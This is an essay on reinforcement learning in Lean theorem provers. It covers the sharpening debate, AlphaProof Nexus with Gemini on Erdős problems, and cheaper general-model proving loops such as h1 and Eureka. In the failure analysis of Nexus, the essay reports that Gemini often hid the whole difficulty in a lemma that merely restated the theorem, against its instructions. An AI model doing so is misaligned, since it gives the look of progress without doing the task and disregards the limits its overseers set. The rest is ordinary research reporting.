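The main objection is that reinforcement learning can reward only what the network already produces. If AlphaProof had never found a proof of a certain kind, it could not have trained on one. On this view, pre-training supplied the skills, and practice only made the network use them more reliably, an effect researchers call sharpening.

Taken literally, the objection is true of any language model and explains little. Such a model gives every possible text some probability, including every proof, so it could in principle write any proof before training, but the probability may be far too small to matter in practice.

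Suppose a proof needs ten unusual tactics and the network suggests each of them 2% of the time. The network then has about a 1 in 10¹⁷ chance of writing the whole proof in one attempt. At a million attempts per second, it would take about 3,000 years on average to succeed. If practice on easier problems raises the probability of each tactic to 50%, the chance becomes 1 in 1,024. A tree search would need far fewer attempts in both cases because it can keep the steps that work, but the trained network would still have a large advantage.

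Learning from easier proofs may also let the prover find proofs that were out of reach when training began. Those proofs then become training data, which may help it find harder ones.

A fair test of what reinforcement learning added would compare two versions of AlphaProof's network, one trained only on human Lean proofs before reinforcement learning began and the other fully trained. Both would attempt the same new problems with the same range of search budgets, without any training on variants of those problems. If the fully trained network's lead disappeared as the budgets grew, reinforcement learning would mainly have saved search time. If it kept solving problems that the earlier network could not solve even with very large budgets, reinforcement learning would have extended its abilities for all practical purposes.

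Google DeepMind's announcement does not report this comparison. Kripner and Straka made a small version of it with their own prover. They started from a network trained on human proofs and ran reinforcement learning three times independently. During training, they measured the success rate on the validation half of miniF2F at several search budgets. After 45 hours, the three runs solved an average of 51.3% of the problems with 256 simulations per problem, and differed by less than half a percentage point. They plot the improvement during training but state only the final rate in the text. A budget of 256 simulations is too small to show whether the network as it was before reinforcement learning would eventually catch up with more search.

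Two older experiments from the background section give clearer evidence. On the hardest artificial inequalities of Polu, Han and colleagues, only the retrained model solved any, however many attempts the original made. The prover of Kaliszyk, Urban and colleagues solved 60% more problems after learning, with the same limit on inferences. It had no pre-training, so practice could not have been bringing out skills learned from human text. But it had practised on the same problems, and its logic was much simpler than Lean's.

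### What happens with many attempts

More recent experiments have tested the sharpening objection directly, by giving models many attempts at each problem before and after reinforcement learning.

In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) took a version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 that had not yet had reinforcement learning and trained it on 9,600 theorems, with 32 attempts at each. They used the standard method of scoring each attempt against the others in its group. They then tested the model on 200 other theorems, with up to 512 attempts at each. The trained model did much better than the original with one to 16 attempts, but its advantage shrank as attempts increased, and with the largest numbers of attempts it did worse.

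A short calculation helps explain this result. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in N independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

Suppose training raises every p by a fifth. The table shows the effect on an easy problem and a hard one.

| Chance per attempt before training | Solved in 1 attempt, before → after | Solved in 512 attempts, before → after |
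|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 50% → 60% | 100% → 100% |
| 1 in 512 | 0.20% → 0.23% | 63% → 70% |

When a model can make many attempts at a theorem, training improves its results only by making rare successes more likely. A study by He and colleagues found that the standard training method seldom did this. They ranked each theorem's valid proofs by the probability the original model assigned to them. Training usually raised the probability of proofs near the top of the ranking, but almost never of those at the bottom.

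They corrected this by rewarding predictable proofs less. A valid proof receives a reward of about 1 if it is the least likely of the 32 attempts and about 0.75 if it is the most likely, while a failed proof still receives nothing. The best version also made two training passes over each batch and kept the model closer to its starting point. During training, with 32 attempts at each theorem, the original model solved 7,707 of the 9,600 theorems, the standard method 7,860 and the new method 8,065. Each theorem came up only once, so the models had not trained on it before.

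They then ran the new method on a larger, harder set of 11,000 theorems. The table compares the result with the original model and with DeepSeek's own version, which was also trained with reinforcement learning.

| Test | Attempts | Original model | DeepSeek's trained version | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out theorems | 32 | 78.3% | 84.8% | 84.3% |
| Held-out theorems | 128 | 83.1% | 87.5% | 88.8% |
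| miniF2F | 32 | 47.1% | 49.2% | 48.8% |
| miniF2F | 128 | 49.2% | 51.2% | 50.6% |

The new method's lead over the original model hardly shrank with four times as many attempts, going from 6.0 to 5.7 points on the held-out theorems and from 1.7 to 1.4 on miniF2F. On the held-out theorems, the new method solved more with 32 attempts than the original model did with 128. Sharpening is therefore a weakness of a particular training method rather than a limit on reinforcement learning in general. DeepSeek's version also kept its lead at 128 attempts, but its training problems, which DeepSeek did not release, may have included some of the held-out theorems.

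Kim and Yun compared two provers before and after their method of rewarding individual tactics. The table gives the change in percentage points.

| Model | Benchmark | 32 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| STP-Lean | miniF2F | +1.2 | +2.5 |
| STP-Lean | ProofNet | +1.4 | −0.1 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, with STP training | miniF2F | +1.4 | +0.6 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, with STP training | ProofNet | +0.8 | +0.8 |

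The gain grew with more attempts in one case, shrank in two and stayed the same in another. Most of the differences are close to the variation between repeated tests, and 64 attempts are too few to settle the question. The starting models had also already been trained with STP, a form of self-play in which a model invents conjectures and tries to prove them. The comparison therefore measures what a short extra round of training on 10,000 examples adds to an extensively trained prover.

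The choice of training problems may also make sharpening more likely, because a model that practises only on problems it can already solve has less opportunity to learn anything new. He and colleagues took most of their theorems from a set that an earlier prover had solved. Ji and colleagues trained only on problems that their own model could sometimes solve.

AlphaProof's training was more favourable in this respect, because it included problems that AlphaProof could not yet solve. Its search could also find proofs that the network would rarely have written in one attempt, and the network then trained on them. These differences make it more likely that practice extended what AlphaProof could prove. But practice can also make a prover's output less varied, as Lin and colleagues found with theirs. A paper by He and colleagues cites a similar result from Dang and others for expert iteration,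 the method closest to AlphaProof's.

The most informative experiment would use theorems that the starting network cannot prove even with a very large search. If the trained network proved some of them within the same search budget, its success would be hard to attribute to sharpening. The 2022 test on artificial inequalities came close to this design, but its problems were far easier than the Olympiad's.

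## Specialized provers and general language models that write Lean

By 2026, general language models could write whole Lean files, read the error messages and correct their own mistakes. This raises the question of whether a prover trained by search, like AlphaProof, still adds anything.

A specialized prover, such as AlphaProof, is a model trained to prove Lean statements. A general agent is an ordinary language model that edits a Lean file, gets errors back from Lean, and tries again. In a hybrid, the general model plans the proof and writes an outline with `sorry` in the gaps, and the specialized prover tries to fill them.

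Some systems fall between these designs. *Seed-Prover 1.5* argues that provers that work tactic by tactic call Lean too often and models that write whole proofs call it too rarely. Its prover is specially trained but works like an agent, checking one lemma at a time. A second trained model turns a prose proof into a Lean outline.

### AlphaProof as a tool for Gemini

Google DeepMind built AlphaProof Nexus, a hybrid system around AlphaProof. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes four versions of it, all of which use Gemini 3.1 Pro to write the proofs.

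| Agent | Can call AlphaProof | Shares outlines between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | No | No |
| Basic with AlphaProof | Yes | No |
| Evolutionary | No | Yes |
| Full | Yes | Yes |

In the basic agent, Gemini receives a Lean file with the theorem and a `sorry` in place of the proof. It edits the file piece by piece, and Lean compiles each new version. If gaps remain when the conversation ends, Gemini records its findings in a comment in the file, and a new conversation starts from that file.

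With AlphaProof available, Gemini can also send it the unfinished goals. AlphaProof returns a proof, a disproof or a report of failure. Proofs go straight into the file. A disproof shows that Gemini's outline depends on a false claim. Each search is short, typically limited to 400 simulations. The team did not use test-time reinforcement learning here because it preferred to use the computation for Gemini.

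The evolutionary and full agents run several copies of Gemini that share a pool of outlines. Lean can check whether a proof is finished, but not how promising an unfinished outline is, so a cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, ranks seven outlines at a time by clarity, plausibility and novelty. The system converts these rankings into Elo ratings, as in chess. It then favours highly rated outlines but gives a bonus to those it has seldom tried, much as AlphaZero chooses moves.

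### Nine Erdős problems and 44 sequence conjectures

The team ran the full agent on 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators. These were all the Erdős problems in Formal Conjectures, a public collection of research problems in Lean, as of early February 2026. The agent solved nine, or 2.5%, for a few hundred dollars each, excluding the money spent on the 344 it failed to solve.

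The nine results come from seven numbered problems, because problems 12 and 741 each contributed two parts. The answer to the second part of problem 12 also settles the first. The results for problems 26 and 138 concern variants, and Erdős did not pose the variant of 26. After the team shared its proofs, commenters noticed that a small change to the construction in the original paper answers both parts of problem 12. Still, both parts had been open since 1970, and several mathematicians had published partial results.

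The agent also tried 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) and proved 44 of them, or 9%. The higher success rate is not surprising, because Gemini had selected these from 2,649 open conjectures, looking for ones that were interesting, not famous and suitable for automated proof. Gemini also translated them into Lean, and to catch bad translations, the agent first had to prove that the formal definition gave the correct opening terms of each sequence. People then checked that the 44 statements were faithful and had not been proved before.

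AlphaProof alone solved none of the nine Erdős problems, even with about 64 TPU-hours for each. This test used only tree search, and test-time training might have improved the result. When Tsoukalas and colleagues replaced the basic agent's planner, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the weaker Gemini 3.0 Flash, the agent solved none of the nine, with or without AlphaProof.

### Dividing up Erdős problem 125

Problem 125 shows how the hybrid works. Let A be the set of whole numbers that use only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3, which begins 0, 1, 3, 4, 9, 10. Let B be the corresponding set in base 4, which begins 0, 1, 4, 5, 16, 17. The set A + B consists of every sum of a number from A and a number from B. The question, open since 1996, is whether A + B has positive lower density, meaning that the fraction of whole numbers below N that belong to A + B stays above some fixed positive level for all large N.

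The Lean file left the answer blank. A shortened record of one run goes as follows:

1. Gemini decided that the answer was no and wrote an outline with four lemmas. Three of them bounded the sizes of A, B and A + B, and the fourth stated that the lower density is zero.
2. AlphaProof worked for ten minutes and proved the three size bounds, but not the fourth lemma, which contained most of the difficulty.
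3. Gemini judged the fourth lemma too large and divided it. One new lemma stated that some power of 3 is very close to some power of 4, and another that A + B has gaps at that scale. The original lemma would then follow from these two.
4. After a few more edits, AlphaProof proved all the remaining goals in less than three minutes.

The close powers matter because they line up the digits in the two bases. For example, 3⁵ = 243 and 4⁴ = 256. The last five base-3 digits of a number in A contribute at most 121, and the last four base-4 digits of a number in B contribute at most 85. The total is at most 206, which is not enough to fill a block of 243 numbers.

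In general, suppose 3ᵏ is slightly smaller than 4ᵐ. Removing the last k digits from the number in A and the last m from the number in B leaves a smaller sum that is also in A + B. Counting the possible remainders gives

share of A + B below 3ᵏN ≤ (C + 1)/3ᵏ × share below N,

C = (4ᵐ − 3ᵏ)N + (3ᵏ − 1)/2 + (4ᵐ − 1)/3.

If the two powers are close enough, the first term of C is negligible and the factor is about 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6. The same argument works if 4ᵐ is the smaller power. Repeating the step with larger scales and closer powers each time makes the share as small as we like. The published proof uses a factor of 0.99, which is weaker but sufficient.

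In this run, Gemini supplied the main idea and AlphaProof proved the pieces. Gemini also used AlphaProof's failure in step 2 to identify which lemma to split.

### How much AlphaProof added

After the main run, Tsoukalas and colleagues tested all four agents on the nine solved problems. To their surprise, the basic agent solved all nine. The table shows how many of ten runs succeeded on each of six of these problems. Each run of the two basic agents was a group of ten independent attempts, while each run of the other two used ten copies of Gemini working together.

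| Erdős problem | Basic | Basic with AlphaProof | Evolutionary | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, first part | 10 | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| 12, second part | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 26 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 125 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 138 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 152 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 1 |

On the other three problems, every agent succeeded at least nine times.

Adding AlphaProof to the basic agent made almost no difference to these success rates, although it lowered the cost on problem 125 and the second part of problem 12. Adding it to the evolutionary agent seems to have helped more. Successes rose from zero to five on problem 125 and from five to ten on problem 138. If AlphaProof had no effect, a gain this large would occur by chance about one time in 60 on each problem. But these are the two most favourable of nine comparisons, and on problem 152 successes fell from three to one.

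The full agent cost between a fifth and a half as much as the basic agents on problems 125 and 138, but about twice as much on the rest. The reported costs exclude AlphaProof's computation, which was about $60 per problem. The team says that including it would not change the comparison beyond the margin of error.

The team compared the agents only on problems that the full agent had already solved, which favours the full agent. The basic agent might have solved some of the other 344. The full agent might also solve more of them on a second try, because its success on problem 152 seems to have been lucky.

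The team also looked at a sample of failures. Gemini often put the whole difficulty into a single lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, even when its instructions forbade this. Other outlines relied on supposedly known theorems that did not exist. A better prover of subgoals would not have fixed either problem, because both were flaws in the outlines.

### A simpler loop with better tools

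The basic agent's success suggested that much of the machinery was unnecessary. In October 2026, Moalla and colleagues tested this with h1, a loop that gives one general model access to Lean and tools for searching Mathlib. The model keeps working until a checker accepts the proof or the money runs out. Periodically, a second call to a language model summarizes the work so far as notes for the next round.

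They compared h1 with AlphaProof Nexus on five of the six problems in the table above, leaving out problem 125. All three systems used Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| System | Average success rate | Average cost of a success |
|---|---|---|
| h1, one attempt | 82.5% | $121 |
| Basic Nexus agent, three attempts | 75.4% | $191 |
| Full Nexus agent | 76% | $317 |

h1 did better at a lower cost, and the $317 does not include AlphaProof's computation. But problem 152 alone accounts for most of the full agent's failures. On the other four problems, its average success rate was 92.5%. The costs also cover only successful searches. Counting failed attempts as well, h1 cost $138.

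The five-problem average omits Problem 125, where the full agent had its clearest advantage, because h1 never solved it. All sixteen attempts timed out while Lean was checking the code. It is unclear from the timeouts whether Gemini lacked the right idea or wrote Lean code that was too slow to check. Sending small goals to a separate prover might help with slow code.

Another test compares h1 with AlphaProof more directly, using 100 problems from Formal Conjectures with known solutions. AlphaProof had solved 50 of them in an earlier evaluation. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive open-weight model, h1 matched that score at an estimated limit of less than $0.30 per problem and solved 64 at $4.89. With the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, it solved 78. The evaluations were separate, so the budgets were not matched.

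A simple loop still needs careful engineering. With Gemini 3 Flash and a limit of $20 per problem, h1 solved 69 of 100 Putnam problems, while AxProverBase, an older simple loop, solved 18. AxProverBase rewrites the whole proof after each round of feedback, whereas h1 makes small edits. Without its search tools and other aids for inspecting and testing Lean code, h1 solved 49.

h1 also settled eight of 236 problems listed as open in Formal Conjectures, two of them after corrections to their statements. This cannot be compared directly with the nine of 353 for AlphaProof Nexus, because the problems were different and h1 used GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model.

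### The 2025 Putnam competition

Developers tested their systems on the twelve new problems from the December 2025 Putnam competition. Ju, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification*, report that Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 and that AxiomProver and the system in *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) each solved all 12. *LEAP* (2026) describes another agent that solved all 12, and compares its running time with theirs. The table also includes results from h1 and Eureka, a public proving service.

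| System | Main component | Solved | Reported time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Seed-Prover 1.5* | Specially trained prover | 11 | Not listed |
| AxiomProver | Not disclosed | 12 | 2,682 minutes |
| *Numina-Lean-Agent* | Several general models | 12 | 3,889 minutes, budget of $1,800 |
| *LEAP* | General models | 12 | 822 minutes |
| h1 | GPT-5.2 | 12 | 9,636 minutes, $565 |
| *Eureka* | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 12 | About $4 in token charges |

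A difference of one problem is weak evidence about which design is better, and the test conditions differed. The $1,800 is a spending limit, while the $565 is the estimated cost of the tokens h1 used. h1 worked from the Numina team's Lean statements, but PutnamBench has its own versions of the same problems. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also came out well after the competition, so its training data may have included solutions. Moalla and colleagues chose GPT-5.2 partly to avoid this risk.

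A5 was the hardest problem for Numina's system. The team set aside $1,000 for it and used a special procedure in which one agent divided the proof among several others, starting from a hint by GPT-5.2. Moalla and colleagues solved A5 with GPT-5.2 in their ordinary loop for $81.52. The choice of model mattered a great deal. With Claude Opus 4.5, the main model in Numina's system, h1 solved only seven of the twelve problems and cost $1,429.

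### Price and breadth

*Eureka*, published in November 2026, gives the strongest evidence that general models can write Lean proofs cheaply. The service runs on research computers at the University of Texas. It proved 670 of the 672 PutnamBench problems, at an average cost of $0.17 per problem across the full set, including failed attempts. This is what the tokens would have cost at DeepSeek's off-peak prices, and it excludes the cost of the computers that ran Lean. An outside estimate for Seed-Prover 1.5 is about $300 per problem, but the two figures were calculated differently.

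Eureka proved 85.7% of the PutnamBench problems on its first attempt and most of the others after restarting from saved work. On mathematical problems, the model produced 59% of its reasoning tokens in the first third of a run, and later it mainly tested small changes in Lean. In effect, a single model first did the planning that Gemini does in the hybrid and then the detailed work that AlphaProof does.

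General models also adapt more easily to other subjects. Eureka completed 850 of 866 tasks that involved proving computer programs correct, and for 77 of them it wrote the programs as well. On VERINA, one of the three test sets, it completed 188 of 189 tasks. Provers trained for mathematics solved 16% to 24% of those tasks with 128 attempts per task, and a prover trained specifically on programs solved 69%. Eureka's much larger budget explains some of the difference.

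### The case for keeping a trained prover

AlphaProof still has practical advantages as a tool for subgoals. Its searches have a fixed limit, so a bad goal cannot use up the whole budget. It can work on many goals at once, and the full agent stores the results so it never searches the same goal twice. A disproof can also keep Gemini from spending hours on an outline that cannot work. Lean checks the finished proof in either design, so a general model's proofs are just as certain, but the cost of its searches can vary widely.

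The main argument against a trained prover is that general models are improving quickly. Users of a simple loop can switch to a better model without changing anything else. On FATE-X, a set of 100 advanced algebra problems, h1 solved 81 with Gemini 3.1 Pro at $113 per problem and 90 with GPT-5.6 Sol at $38 per problem. Tsoukalas and colleagues chose the full agent for their main run because simple loops were weak on competition problems when they planned the run. They now think the full agent's remaining advantage on the hardest problems may shrink.

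Dividing a proof into parts also works without a specially trained prover. Ju and colleagues built one agent, running on GPT-5.4, that writes a proof in ordinary language, and another that translates it into Lean and fills in missing steps. The agents solved a commutative algebra problem that had been open since 2014, and they checked the proof in Lean.

The evidence that AlphaProof helps a strong general model therefore comes mostly from Erdős problems 125 and 138. A better test would run h1 with and without the option of calling AlphaProof on a new set of open problems, at the same total cost. The problems would have to be chosen before either version had tried them.
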